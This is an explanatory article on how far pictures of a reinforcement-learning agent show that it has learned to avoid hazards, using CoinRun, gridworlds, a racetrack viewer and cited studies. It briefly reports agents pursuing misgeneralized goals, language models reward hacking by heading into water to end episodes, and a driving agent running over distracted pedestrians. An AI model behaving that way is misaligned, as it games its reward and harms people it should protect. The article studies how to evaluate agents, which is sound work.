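# Judging from visualisations whether a reinforcement-learning agent has learned to avoid hazards

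## The agent, its network and the kinds of picture made of it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The program is called the agent, and everything it acts on is its environment, which might be a video game or a warehouse floor. The agent receives numerical rewards for its actions but isn't told which action is right. Training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely.

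Most interesting environments contain hazards, which end the attempt or reduce the reward if the agent touches them. People who train agents want to know whether an agent has learned to avoid these hazards. The rule the agent follows is usually stored in a neural network as numbers that can't be read as instructions, so researchers often make a picture of some part of it and judge from that. For example, they may colour in a map of the agent's actions, or lay a heat map over what it sees, and conclude that it has learned to avoid lava. The reliability of such a conclusion depends a good deal on what information was used to make the picture.

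### States, rewards and values

Sutton and Barto's textbook gives the standard formal account in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. It divides the interaction between agent and environment into time steps. At step t the environment is in a state Sₜ and the agent picks an action Aₜ. One step later the agent receives a reward Rₜ₊₁, which is a single number, and the environment is in a new state Sₜ₊₁. The state must include everything about the past that affects the future. Many agents receive only an observation, which Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, describes as partial information about the state. For example, if an agent observes only what is on the screen, its observation omits a saw just beyond the edge, even though the saw is part of the state.

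One attempt at the task, from the start to some final state, is an episode. What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards still to come, in which later rewards count for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1. At 0 only the next reward counts, and the closer γ is to 1, the more weight the agent gives to later rewards.

The policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The textbook's opening chapter, *Introduction*, treats it as the core of the agent because the policy alone determines behaviour. The value function, v(s), is the expected return from state s if the agent keeps following its policy. The Q-value, q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The value of a state is the average of its Q-values, each weighted by the probability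 of the action: v(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) q(s, a). These definitions are exact, but a trained agent has only estimates of the values, which can be wrong.

A state's value depends on the agent's policy, so low values near a hazard don't show that the agent avoids it. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* has an example on a five-by-five grid where bumping into the outer edge gives a reward of −1 and leaving either of two special squares gives +10 or +5. The agent moves in each of the four directions with equal probability. With γ at 0.9, every square along the bottom edge has a negative value, down to −2.0 in one corner, because the agent keeps bumping into the wall. Someone who coloured the squares by value would get a red strip there and might well mistake it for a sign that the agent keeps away from the edge.

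The same chapter advises designers to use the reward to specify what they want and let the agent learn how to achieve it. It gives the example of a chess program that, if rewarded for capturing pieces, might find a way to capture them while losing games. CoinRun follows this advice strictly, which has consequences for its hazards.

### CoinRun

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to measure how well agents cope with levels they have never seen. The character starts at the far left and a single coin lies at the far right, with obstacles in between. The episode ends when the character hits an obstacle and dies, when it takes the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. A generator builds each level from a seed number. It first draws a difficulty from 1 to 3, which affects the number and size of the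 level's sections and how often obstacles occur. There are 2³² seeds, over four billion, so an agent can train for a very long time and rarely see the same level twice.

In 2020 researchers trained a CoinRun agent in order to look inside it. Their version of the game has three hazards: buzzsaws that stay where they are, enemies that walk left and right, and lava at the bottom of chasms. There are also harmless boxes, which the character can walk past or stand on. The agent receives one colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, centred on the character, and has no memory of earlier images. A still image does not show how fast the character is moving, so the game paints two small squares in the top left corner whose shades give the horizontal and vertical velocity. The agent has nine actions. Four are left, right, down and up, two are upward diagonals, and three do nothing. After about two billion time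 steps of training, it failed roughly one level in 200.

The only reward is a fixed bonus for getting the coin. If that bonus is 1, the value of a state is the chance of getting the coin, discounted by a factor of 0.999 for each step it takes. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that an optimal agent needs between 50 and 500 steps to finish a level. A coin that the agent is certain to reach is therefore worth about 0.95 if it is 50 steps away and about 0.61 if it is 500 steps away.

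Falling into lava carries no penalty of its own. It gives a return of zero, exactly as running out of time does. A hazard matters only because the agent will then fail to get the coin. Suppose that, in front of a saw, jumping gives a 95 per cent chance of getting the coin and walking on gives 5 per cent. The Q-values of the two actions are then about 0.95 and 0.05, a little less after discounting, and that difference is the agent's only reason to jump. Waiting ten steps for an enemy to turn round reduces the value by about 1 per cent, so waiting is worthwhile if it improves the chance of success by more than that. Where the coin is out of reach, dying does not reduce the return. It is therefore slightly odd to say that a CoinRun agent "has learned to avoid lava", since the reward favours avoiding lava only on the way to a coin.

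### From an image to an action

The agent's rule is a convolutional network, the usual type for images. Its input is 64 × 64 × 3 numbers, one for each pixel in each of red, green and blue. The first layer has 16 filters, each a small block of numbers covering 7 by 7 pixels in all three colours. The network slides each filter across the image. At every position it multiplies the pixel values by the filter's numbers, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero. Each filter produces a new grid, called a channel, with high numbers wherever the image resembles the filter's pattern. The next layer does the same to the 16 channels, so its filters respond to combinations of the patterns found by the first. Between some of the layers, a pooling step condenses each two-by-two block into one number, which lets later filters cover more of the screen.

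This agent has five convolutional layers. After them come two dense layers, of 256 and 512 units, in which every unit takes input from every unit of the layer before, and then a final layer that produces ten numbers. One of the ten is the estimate of the value function. The other nine, one for each action, are scores z₁ to z₉, and a formula named softmax turns them into probabilities:

probability of action i = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₉))

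The agent then picks its action at random according to these probabilities, so even a well-trained agent will occasionally pick a bad one. Unlucky picks contributed to some of this agent's failures.

The training method, proximal policy optimisation, uses both the policy output, called the actor, and the value output, called the critic. It makes an action more likely when play afterwards went better than the value estimate had predicted, and less likely when it went worse. The network does not output Q-values, so they would have to be estimated separately before anyone could picture them for the CoinRun agent. Some other designs do output them, such as the Deep Q-Network, which Saulières mentions among the best-known. It estimates a Q-value for every action, so these values can be pictured directly, and the agent can simply take the action with the highest.

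The weights are the numbers in the filters and dense layers, and this network has well over 200,000 of them. Training sets the weights, and afterwards they stay the same whatever is on the screen. The activations are the numbers the layers compute from a particular image, and they change with every frame. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) compare the weights to the compiled instructions of a computer program and the neurons, roughly, to the registers or variables that hold a running program's values.

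Activations can show what happened inside the network when a particular saw came into view, but not what would happen with saws that never appeared. Weights are the same whether or not a level contains saws. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a study of a quite different sort of network, describes weights as attractive because they give the direct effect of one unit on another in every context. It also found that large weights can join parts that have no useful connection, so a large weight in a picture of the network does not necessarily affect behaviour.

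The CoinRun agent's network is an existing architecture cut from twelve convolutional layers to five to make it easier to interpret. Most of the features that researchers could later interpret, including those that respond to saws and enemies, were in the third layer.

### What a score leaves out

People want to know what an agent will do in places where nobody has tested it. They can't predict this from its score alone, even if it finishes 199 levels in 200, because quite different habits can produce the same score.

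Cobbe and colleagues trained one of their networks on only 100 levels. It solved 99.4 per cent of those levels and 66.6 per cent of new ones. The same architecture, trained on an unlimited supply of levels, solved 98.1 per cent in training and 98.3 per cent of new levels. Much of what the first agent had learned evidently applied only to its 100 training levels, so its slightly higher training score did not mean it was better at getting past obstacles.

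Testing on fresh levels deals with that problem, but an agent can still learn the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on a slightly different version of CoinRun, with the coin in its usual place beside a wall at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agents mostly ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned identical rewards throughout training, so training scores could not have shown which goal the agents had learned. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with the same result, and also found that an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level coped with coins in any position.

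Langosco and colleagues then compared their agent's two outputs, the policy and the value estimate. Across 950 images, the value estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The value estimate peaked just before the wall, so an agent that acted on it should have stopped there or come back. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. The policy and value function had learned different things from the same training. This seems an important warning for anyone using a picture of the value function to judge whether an agent avoids hazards, because the policy controls the character's movements.

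People sometimes infer avoidance from the score itself. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected a moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50 per cent. The paper suggests this may simply be because the standard agent learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. That is plausible, but a difference of 3.63 percentage points cannot show which of these the agent learned to avoid, if any. Counting collisions with each hazard would be better evidence, although an agent could also keep that count low by jumping nearly all the time, without responding to saws at all.

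### Four kinds of picture

Researchers have therefore looked for ways to show what lies behind the score. There are a great many. Saulières sorts his 250-odd papers by what they explain (a whole policy, a stretch of play or a single action) and by how they explain it, and notes that the field has no agreed classification. Four kinds of picture come up when the question is about hazards:

- A policy map shows, for many states at once, which action the policy prefers.
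- A saliency map is a heat map over one observation that shows which parts of it most affect the network's output.
- A picture of an internal feature shows what a particular direction in a layer's activations responds to, often through the recorded observations that activate it most strongly.
- A picture of weights shows the fixed numbers that connect one part of the network to another, usually as small coloured grids.

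A policy map needs only the agent's outputs, provided somebody can put the agent into many states and lay those states out on a page. This is simple on a grid of squares but awkward in CoinRun, where every state is a whole scene. A saliency map needs one image and a way to measure how much each part of it influences the output. The overview *Post-Hoc Approaches to Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents* distinguishes methods that use gradients (how much the output would shift if a pixel changed slightly) from methods that alter part of the image and observe the output. It recommends saliency maps mainly as a source of hypotheses, because they have misled people about what agents do.

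Feature pictures require access to the activations and a stock of recorded play. Pictures of the weights need no recorded play, but they are the hardest to read. Voss and colleagues point out that people can view a first-layer filter directly as a small image, since its inputs are red, green and blue. But each filter in the third convolutional layer of the CoinRun agent takes in 32 unlabelled channels. Researchers usually label these channels using feature pictures, and if a feature has the wrong label, the picture of the weights will be wrong in the same way.

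## What it means to say that an agent has learned to avoid a hazard

Someone looking at any of the four kinds of picture may conclude that "the agent has learned to avoid saws", but people mean several different things by this. The weakest claim is only about how often the agent touches a saw, while the strongest is about one part of the network and how that part affects the agent's actions. A count of collisions is good evidence for the weakest claim but hardly any for the strongest.

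### Four claims

From weakest to strongest, an avoidance claim can be any of these:

- Low contact: the agent has a low contact rate with the hazard.
- Response: the agent's actions change because the hazard is there, in a way that makes contact less likely.
- Detection: the network contains a feature that detects the hazard.
- Cause: that feature causes the avoiding action.

Claims lower on the list need more access to the agent and more careful experiments, but they don't always imply the claims above them. An agent can respond to saws and still hit many of them because it jumps too late, and a network can contain a saw detector that has no effect on the agent's actions.

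Low contact is the easiest claim to refute, because a researcher can set a limit and check whether the number of collisions exceeds it. The 2020 CoinRun agent died on a saw in 0.37 per cent of 10,000 levels, which most people would call low. Smaller samples can mislead, because an agent that hits a saw in 3 per cent of levels still has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 100 levels without hitting one.

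The contact rate also depends on where the agent is tested and whether the researcher counts contacts made during training. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) trained agents on five-by-five grids with one goal square (reward +1) and one lava square (reward −1). Agents that performed perfectly on their training grids could still walk into lava on new ones, and a standard Deep Q-Network did so even after training on 1,000 grids. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested two algorithms on an island game in which a robot has to reach a goal without stepping into the surrounding water. Both algorithms solved the game, but each stepped into the water more than 100 times while learning, and a contact rate measured only at the end of training would leave out those contacts.

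### How contact can be low without a response

Sometimes something other than the policy prevents contact with a hazard. Engineers can add a safety layer, or shield, that checks each action and replaces unsafe ones. The simplest shield in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) substitutes a fallback action. The agent in those experiments observes only its own coordinates, so nothing in its observation shows where the hazards are. Kenton and colleagues similarly used a separately trained classifier that blocks an action if it predicts lava, then tries the action with the next-highest Q-value. In one scene they show, one of their nine networks gives its highest Q-value to stepping left into the lava, and the classifier would have stopped it. A claim that an agent avoids lava should therefore specify whether it is about the network's policy or the combined system,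 since only the combined system responds to the lava in that scene.

An agent may also have memorised a safe route. If it always trains on the same level, it can get past every saw by repeating a fixed list of moves, without using the saws' positions. Placing a new saw on the route exposes this, because the agent walks into it.

An agent may also stay clear of a hazard only because its goal lies in another direction. An agent that always runs right will never touch lava at the left-hand end of a level, and a map of its movements would look the same as if it had learned to avoid the lava. Placing lava between the agent and its goal would test whether it has.

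An agent may also ignore the hazard and still have a low contact rate, because the hazard either moves aside by itself or seldom gets in the way. Its record can be excellent until the hazard behaves differently.

### Testing for a response

Watching the agent play normally won't separate these cases from a real response. An agent that is good at keeping away from lava will rarely be next to any, so recordings of its play contain few of the situations that matter. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, therefore recommend intervening in a simulator. The researcher can rewind an episode, make a lava tile appear beside the agent and let play continue from there. If a is an action that would take the agent into the hazard's position, response requires that

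P(a | do(hazard present)) < P(a | do(hazard absent))

The "do" means the researcher sets the condition instead of waiting for it to occur. If the first probability is at least as large as the second, the response claim is false for that situation.

Déletang and colleagues show why the "do" matters. Their example uses a reward pill instead of a hazard, but the same reasoning applies. The agent walks down a T-shaped maze and turns left or right to get the pill. Agent A trained only in mazes where the floor, grass or sand, always matched the side with the pill. Agent B trained with all four combinations of floor and pill side. In ordinary play on the matched mazes, both agents turned left with probability 0.996 when the pill was on the left. The researchers then moved the pill at random without changing the floor. When they placed it on the left, agent B still turned left with probability 0.996,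 but agent A did so with probability 0.536.

The arithmetic behind the fall is short. Write T for the turn, R for the pill's side and F for the floor. Ordinary observation gives

P(T=left | R=left) = Σ_f P(T=left | F=f, R=left) P(F=f | R=left)

In the matched mazes, a pill on the left always comes with the same floor, so that floor gets all the weight, and an agent that goes entirely by the floor scores 1. Intervening on the pill breaks the link between pill and floor, so the last factor becomes P(F=f), which is one half for each floor. The same agent now scores ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½, close to agent A's result. If the maze had a saw at one end in place of the pill, an agent that turned away from it because of the floor would have an almost perfect safety record without responding to saws.

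The agent's actions must also change in the right direction, away from the hazard. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes language models trained on the island game of Leike and colleagues. The smaller ones learned to head for the water. Entering the water ends the episode, as reaching the goal does, and every step loses a point, so drowning quickly scored better than wandering without finding the goal. The paper attributes this behaviour to the models mistaking water for the goal. If so, the water affected their actions by attracting them. A model with 14 billion parameters reached the goal in one training run, but not consistently across runs.

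### Detection, and whether it matters

To refute a detection claim, a researcher looks for saws that leave the feature inactive, or for harmless things, such as boxes, that activate it just as strongly. The claim has to name the feature, because the claim that a saw detector exists somewhere in the network is nearly impossible to refute. For an agent that responds to saws, that vaguer claim is also close to trivial, since information about the saw must get from the image to the action somehow. The information need not pass through a single direction in one layer. When researchers removed the saw feature they had found in the 2020 CoinRun agent, the agent hit far more saws but still dodged many, so it must have had some other way of detecting them. An agent can therefore respond to saws even when the named feature does not detect them.

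A network can also detect a hazard without that detection causing the agent to avoid it. Suppose a saw feature in the CoinRun network lowers the value estimate but has no effect on the action scores. Dataset examples for the feature would show saws, and the value estimate would drop whenever a saw came into view, but the agent would act exactly as if the feature were missing. Ablating the feature can test for this. If the agent still dodges saws as well as before, it did not need the feature to do so, although a backup elsewhere in the network could hide a real effect.

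An agent could predict a bad outcome without acting on the prediction, and Kenton and colleagues have evidence that comes close to showing this. They simplified CoinRun until lava was the only obstacle and trained five agents on the same small set of levels. On 1,000 new levels, they combined the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the five value estimates into a warning score, U = αμ + βσ, which predicted falls into lava better than chance. The disagreement between the agents, σ, helped most when they had trained on only 10 levels and the fall was one step away.

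Arguably, it would be wrong to read too much into this because of its timing. In this version of the game, a character that has jumped badly can't avoid the lava once it is in the air.

One step before a fall, the agent can no longer avoid it. Predictions made ten steps ahead, when a different jump might still have helped, were clearly worse than those made one step ahead. The agents' value estimates may therefore have reflected the danger too late, which is a different fault from an agent continuing even though its estimates reflected the danger in time.

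### A form for stating the claim

Many claims based on pictures are too vague for any of these tests. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about agents that other researchers had supported with saliency maps, and only three came with more direct experimental evidence. One of the 46 was that an agent had noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy. It is hard to think of an observation that would rule out this misunderstanding.

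Atrey and colleagues recommend a standard form with three parts to fill in:

{concept} is salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation} resulting in {behaviour}

"Salient" here means that the concept stands out on a saliency map. For a saw in CoinRun, the form might read:

{a saw} is salient ⟹ the agent has learned to {identify a saw within jumping distance} resulting in {jumping before it reaches the saw}

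A researcher can test each part separately. The saw is not salient if changing its pixels affects the output no more than changing a patch of background. The representation is in doubt if no feature distinguishes near saws from distant ones, or saws from boxes. The behaviour is absent if the agent walks into the saw. "Resulting in" is the causal claim, which is false if the agent jumps just as reliably after the feature is ablated. The arrow is only a proposed inference, since a saw can be salient for other reasons, such as its effect on the value estimate.

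The behaviour should be worded as a response to the hazard. One of Atrey and colleagues' examples, from the maze game Amidar, ends in "successful avoidance of enemy collision", and their experiments went against the link it proposed between saliency and nearby enemies. Successful avoidance only means low contact, so an agent with a lucky route would satisfy that part of the sentence. "Jumping before it reaches the saw" has the same weakness, because an agent that jumps all the time also does that. "Jumping more often in front of a saw than at the same spot with the saw removed" is better because it describes a response to the saw.

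### Lava that moves after training

The lava world of Leike and colleagues is a hard case for these definitions. The agent must cross a lava lake by a bridge to reach a goal worth 50 points. It loses a point at every step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. The agent trains on a single layout and is tested with the bridge one square further up or down. It receives the whole grid as numbers, so its observation includes the bridge's new position.

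Leike and colleagues trained Rainbow, an extension of the Deep Q-Network, and A2C, an actor-critic method, for a million steps each. On the new layout, Rainbow's average return was −72.5 and A2C's was −78.5. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the entire episode.

Those returns can't be converted into contact rates, because the averages mix two different failures, running out of time and touching lava. An agent that bumps into a wall for 100 steps gets −100 and never touches lava. In their own experiments, Kenton and colleagues counted running out of time as an acceptable failure and only lava as a catastrophe.

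The agents that ran at the lava had evidently not learned to respond to its position. The agents that bumped into walls are harder to classify. They had presumably stopped following their old route because the lava had moved, and bumping into a wall does make contact with the lava less likely, so on a literal reading of the definition above, they responded to the hazard. But few people would say that they had learned to avoid lava, and testing several lava positions can exclude them. The agent should change course when the lava is in its way and carry on as usual when the lava has moved somewhere harmless. An agent thrown off by any unfamiliar layout will fail the second requirement.

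Leike and colleagues also describe two ways to succeed. A closed-loop policy senses where the lava is and steers around it. An open-loop policy takes a route that stays as far as possible from the lava in the training layout, so that a small shift does no harm. Under the definitions, the open-loop agent would have low contact before and after the shift but no response, because its actions would not change. This is stricter than everyday English, in which keeping well clear of something counts as avoiding it. The strictness seems worthwhile, because the open-loop agent is safe only if the lava moves less than the margin its route allows, and a map of its actions wouldn't show whether it could cope with a larger shift. Leike and colleagues still value the open-loop approach as protection against changes that occur between one observation and the next.

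Training on a single layout arguably gave the agents no reason to learn anything about moving lava. Their bad scores show what these agents learned, but other training can produce better ones. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, the language models' scores on this problem were strongly negative before training, then rose steadily, with validation scores close behind.

### Pedestrians who stop being careful

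In *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) tried to find out what an agent had failed to learn by generating pictures of situations it would rate as bad. They recorded 10,000 frames of the agent acting and used them to train a generator, a network that turns a list of 100 numbers into a new frame. The training penalised errors most heavily in the parts of the frame that most affected the policy, and required the agent's outputs on a rebuilt frame to match its outputs on the original. They then searched for lists of numbers whose frames produced a chosen output from the agent.

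To find bad situations for an agent with Q-values q₁ to qₘ, the search minimises

T⁻ = Σᵢ qᵢ exp(βqᵢ) / Σₖ exp(βqₖ)

This is a weighted average in which the largest Q-value dominates if β is large. It is low only when even the best action has a poor estimated return.

They applied the method to agents in a driving simulator. One agent was trained to drive fast without swerving or hitting people crossing the road. When the researchers searched for frames that would make it brake, cars and people appeared most prominently. Some frames showed an empty road, which revealed that the agent also braked for no reason.

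Another agent trained among "reasonable" pedestrians, who crossed at traffic lights or when no car was coming. Rupprecht and colleagues generated frames with a low expected return. The 16 they show include traffic lights, other cars and junctions, but none shows the car about to hit a person. They suspected that the agent had not learned how serious it is to hit someone. When they moved it to a simulator with "distracted" pedestrians, who crossed while looking at their phones, it ran people over.

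Contact in training had been low because the pedestrians kept out of the agent's way. The pictures gave the researchers a good reason to run the second test, but would have been weak evidence alone. The generator was trained on frames in which people kept out of the way, so it may have been poor at drawing near-collisions whatever the agent had learned. On average, its frames differed from the closest training frame in about a quarter of their pixels, which shows some novelty but not that it could draw a near-collision. Running the same search on an agent trained among distracted pedestrians would have helped to show whether the pictures reflected what the agent had learned or the generator's limits.

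Their result for the submarine game Seaquest is a little more direct because it concerns the choice of action. When oxygen runs low, the only sensible move is up to the surface. The researchers searched for frames that gave each action a high Q-value and found low-oxygen frames for every action. They then watched the agent play, and it died mainly of suffocation rather than from collisions with enemies.

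The driving test shows that the agent does not keep its contact with distracted pedestrians low, although Rupprecht and colleagues give no collision rate. It doesn't quite show that the agent fails to respond to them, because a car that brakes too late can hit people just as one that never brakes can. To tell these apart, a researcher would need to show the agent the same stretch of road with and without a pedestrian and compare the probability that it brakes.

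## Maps of the action chosen in each state

A policy map covers many situations, whereas comparing one stretch of road with and without a pedestrian tests only one. It is also closer to behaviour than the other three kinds of picture because it shows the agent's choices directly. Even if every arrow beside a lava pit points away from the pit, whether we can conclude that the agent has learned to avoid lava depends on how the arrows were calculated and which states were left off the map.

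### From probabilities to arrows

To map a maze, a researcher places the agent on each free square, runs the network and records the action probabilities. The simplest map has one arrow per square, pointing in the direction of the most probable action. If the network outputs Q-values instead, the arrow shows the action with the highest Q-value.

The other common method combines all the actions into one arrow. Each action a gets a vector eₐ of length 1 in the direction it moves the agent, and standing still gets a vector of length zero. The arrow for state s is the sum of these vectors, weighted by probability:

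d(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) eₐ

In a maze with four directions, the two components of the arrow are

x = π(right|s) − π(left|s)

y = π(up|s) − π(down|s)

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) calls this a net probability vector. If an agent goes right with probability 0.8, left with 0.1 and up with 0.1, the arrow is (0.7, 0.1), which is long and points almost directly right. The arrow's length roughly indicates how strongly the policy favours one direction.

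Opposite actions cancel, however, which matters most around hazards. Suppose a saw is directly ahead, which is up on the map, and the agent goes left or right with probability 0.5 each. Then x = 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and y = 0 − 0 = 0, so the arrow vanishes even though the agent never moves into the saw. The square is also blank if the agent always stands still, or if it moves in each of the four directions with probability 0.25 and so walks into the saw a quarter of the time.

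Cancellation can also make a dangerous policy look safe. If the agent goes forward with probability 0.45, back with 0.45 and right with 0.1, the map shows a short arrow to the right, as if the agent were stepping around the saw, but it walks into the saw 45 per cent of the time. Maps of the most probable action can also hide danger. With probabilities of 0.4 for left, 0.35 for forward and 0.25 for right, the arrow points left, but the agent hits the saw 35 per cent of the time.

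A single arrow cannot fully represent five action probabilities. Because the probabilities add up to 1, four of them can vary independently, but an arrow can vary only in length and direction. In CoinRun, which has nine actions, eight probabilities can vary independently. A researcher can draw a separate arrow for each action, but this makes the picture crowded. For a claim about avoidance, it would be simpler to colour each square by the total probability of the actions that lead into the hazard.

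### Two paths past a cliff

The cliff-walking example in Sutton and Barto's textbook is small enough for a complete map. The agent starts in the bottom left corner of a grid and has to reach the bottom right corner. A cliff fills the bottom row between them. The agent loses one point for each step and 100 for stepping off the cliff, which also puts it back at the start. Its position is the entire state, and its moves always work, so one arrow per square shows what it does in every state.

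The example compares two algorithms that keep a table of Q-values. Suppose the agent takes action A in state S, receives reward R and arrives in state S′. Each algorithm then moves its estimate of Q(S, A) a little towards a target:

Q-learning: R + γ maxₐ Q(S′, a)

SARSA: R + γ Q(S′, A′)

Here A′ is the action the agent actually takes next. While learning, both agents explore by taking a random action 10 per cent of the time and the action with the highest Q-value otherwise. SARSA's estimates therefore include the reward lost through the agent's random moves, whereas Q-learning's are calculated as if the agent will always take the best action from the next step on.

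Q-learning finds the shortest path, which runs along the edge of the cliff. SARSA learns a longer path through the upper part of the grid. The Q-learning agent has the better path but earns less reward during training, because its random moves occasionally take it over the edge.

From a square beside the cliff, the exploring agent has a 0.1 × ¼, or 2.5 per cent, chance of stepping over the edge at random. In the usual grid, which is twelve squares wide, the short path passes ten such squares, so the chance of at least one fall on the way across is about 22 per cent. The agent loses an extra 2.5 points on average at each of those squares. Moving up a row and back down again loses only two extra points over the whole trip, so SARSA learns to take that route.

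Following the arrows from the bottom left of either map gives a path that avoids the cliff, so an agent that always takes its preferred action has a contact rate of zero. But the arrows don't show the random moves the agent makes while it is still exploring, which raise its contact rate on the short path well above zero. A reader therefore has to know how the agent picks its actions as well as which ones it prefers. This also applies to the CoinRun agent, whose choices stay random after training.

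SARSA's detour is a response to the agent's own random moves, so the two maps don't show that only SARSA has learned to avoid the cliff. Sutton and Barto point out that if exploration were gradually reduced to zero, both methods would end up with the path along the edge.

Neither map supports the stronger claim that the agent responds to the cliff. The tables hold one set of Q-values per position and contain nothing about where the cliff is. If somebody moved the cliff after training, both agents would keep following their old arrows, even over the edge, until further learning changed their tables.

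### A car that has a speed

A flat map has to leave something out when a state includes more than a position. *Glyph-Based Visual Analysis of Q-Learning Based Action Policy Ensembles on Racetrack*, by Groß, Klauck and colleagues, presents a viewer meant to help engineers decide whether to trust a policy in such a case. Racetrack is a driving task on a grid, in which a car has to reach a goal line without crashing into a wall. The state consists of the car's position and velocity, each with a horizontal and a vertical part. At each step the agent accelerates by one unit in one of eight directions or leaves the velocity unchanged. The road is slippery, so the chosen acceleration sometimes has no effect.

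A map at one velocity does not show whether the car can still stop. In the usual form of the game, the car first changes its velocity and then moves by the new one. Braking from speed 4 therefore takes 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 squares, and braking from speed 5 takes 10. With 8 free squares ahead, the car can stop from speed 4 but not from speed 5, even if the policy brakes as hard as possible in both cases. If the brakes slip once at speed 4, the car moves 4 squares before it starts to slow down, so it needs 10 squares to stop and hits the wall.

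The smallest of the three tracks has 233 free squares and the viewer can handle 121 velocities, so there are 28,193 states. A map at one velocity shows less than 1 per cent of them. The viewer can also pack several velocities into each square as smaller symbols, or run the car from a chosen state and draw its path. Even so, Groß and colleagues use maps at zero velocity in all three of their case studies. A car that starts from rest moves at most one square in its first step, so walls are easiest to avoid at that velocity.

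The viewer has three kinds of symbol, or glyph, which show increasing amounts of detail:

- Chosen Action is a coloured raindrop that points in the direction of the acceleration with the highest Q-value. If that action is to leave the velocity alone, the drop becomes a black circle.
- Directional Aggregation is a raindrop that combines the Q-values of all nine actions into one direction.
- The Q-Glyph shows all nine Q-values separately. Eight spikes stand around a circle, pointing outwards for positive values and inwards for negative ones, and a ring in the middle represents the ninth action.

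Directional Aggregation is similar to the probability-weighted arrow but uses Q-values as weights. It multiplies each acceleration by its Q-value, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and averages the results. An action with a negative Q-value therefore pulls the drop in the direction opposite to its acceleration.

This can make the drop point away from a wall while the car accelerates towards it. Suppose that accelerating straight ahead has a scaled Q-value of 0.6, the highest of the nine, and the two forward diagonals have −1 each. The three backward actions and the two sideways ones have 0.5 each. The sideways actions cancel, and the forward part of the average is (0.6 − 1 − 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5) / 9, or about −0.32. The drop therefore points backwards, although the agent accelerates straight ahead. It is a reasonable summary of the Q-values, but reading it as a map of the policy would give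 the opposite of the chosen action in this state.

The scaling also hides Q-values that are outside the possible range. All rewards in the task lie between −100 and 100, and Groß and colleagues state that true Q-values must lie in the same range. Their networks predicted some values slightly above 100 and others of −1,500 or lower. A return of −1,500 is impossible, so such an estimate suggests that the network's values for bad actions are unreliable.

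After consulting experts on the task, the researchers decided to draw all values below −100 as −100, so an estimate of −110 looks the same as one of −1,500. The viewer can also scale by the largest absolute value in the data, but if that is 1,500, Q-values of 90 and −90 become 0.06 and −0.06 and look almost alike. Errors in the size of the estimates may not affect the driving at all, since the car takes the action with the highest Q-value no matter how far below it the others lie, but they do limit what a viewer can infer from the length of a spike.

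### Whether people can read the glyphs

Groß and colleagues tested the viewer on 20 people who already knew about policies and neural-network training. Each participant received a manual and spent an hour or two with the tool. In the first task, they looked for regions where a single policy was weak or dangerous and answered 84 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly. In the second, they compared several policies. When the researchers suggested regions where a policy might have become worse with further training, participants identified 80 per cent correctly. When participants had to find such regions themselves, 95 per cent of their answers were correct.

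Participants also had to pick the best of nine discount rates. 43 per cent chose 0.95 and 38 per cent chose 0.99, both of which the researchers considered good choices. The favourite glyph of 55 per cent was Chosen Action, which shows the least information, while 30 per cent, mainly the more experienced participants, preferred the Q-Glyph.

These results suggest that trained people can read the glyphs, but are weaker evidence that the glyphs show whether a car will crash. The researchers report no comparison group that worked from a plain table or recordings of the car, and no check of the participants' answers against measured crash rates. Calculating those rates for every state would require formal verification, which Groß and colleagues describe as exceedingly hard for networks in large state spaces.

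Their own case studies show that the maps need careful reading. In one, they compared a policy from the end of training with one saved 70 per cent of the way through. At several squares the earlier policy steered towards the goal and the later one stood still, so they recommended the earlier one. That is sensible if the aim is to reach the goal. But a stationary car can't hit a wall, so the later policy would have the lower contact rate from those squares, and somebody judging by crashes alone might well prefer it.

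In another case study, the action chosen at two squares in a dead end led the car out. The Q-Glyphs showed barely any difference between the Q-values of the other accelerations, and the researchers concluded only that the agent "might have learned" to avoid the crash. Their caution seems right. A map of chosen actions alone would have shown two drops pointing out of the dead end, which would have looked like clear evidence of avoidance without the Q-values that raised the doubt.

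### Walls in a maze

*[ASoT] Policy Trajectory Visualization*, a short post from a research training programme in the winter of 2022, follows one arrow map through the whole of training, whereas the earlier maps each show a policy at only one or two moments. The agent is a mouse that looks for cheese in a maze, one of the agents that Langosco and colleagues trained for their work on wrongly learned goals. According to the post, the network learns to avoid different walls at different times, such as those in the bottom right and the middle left of the maze. The post infers from this that the mouse must see more than its immediate surroundings.

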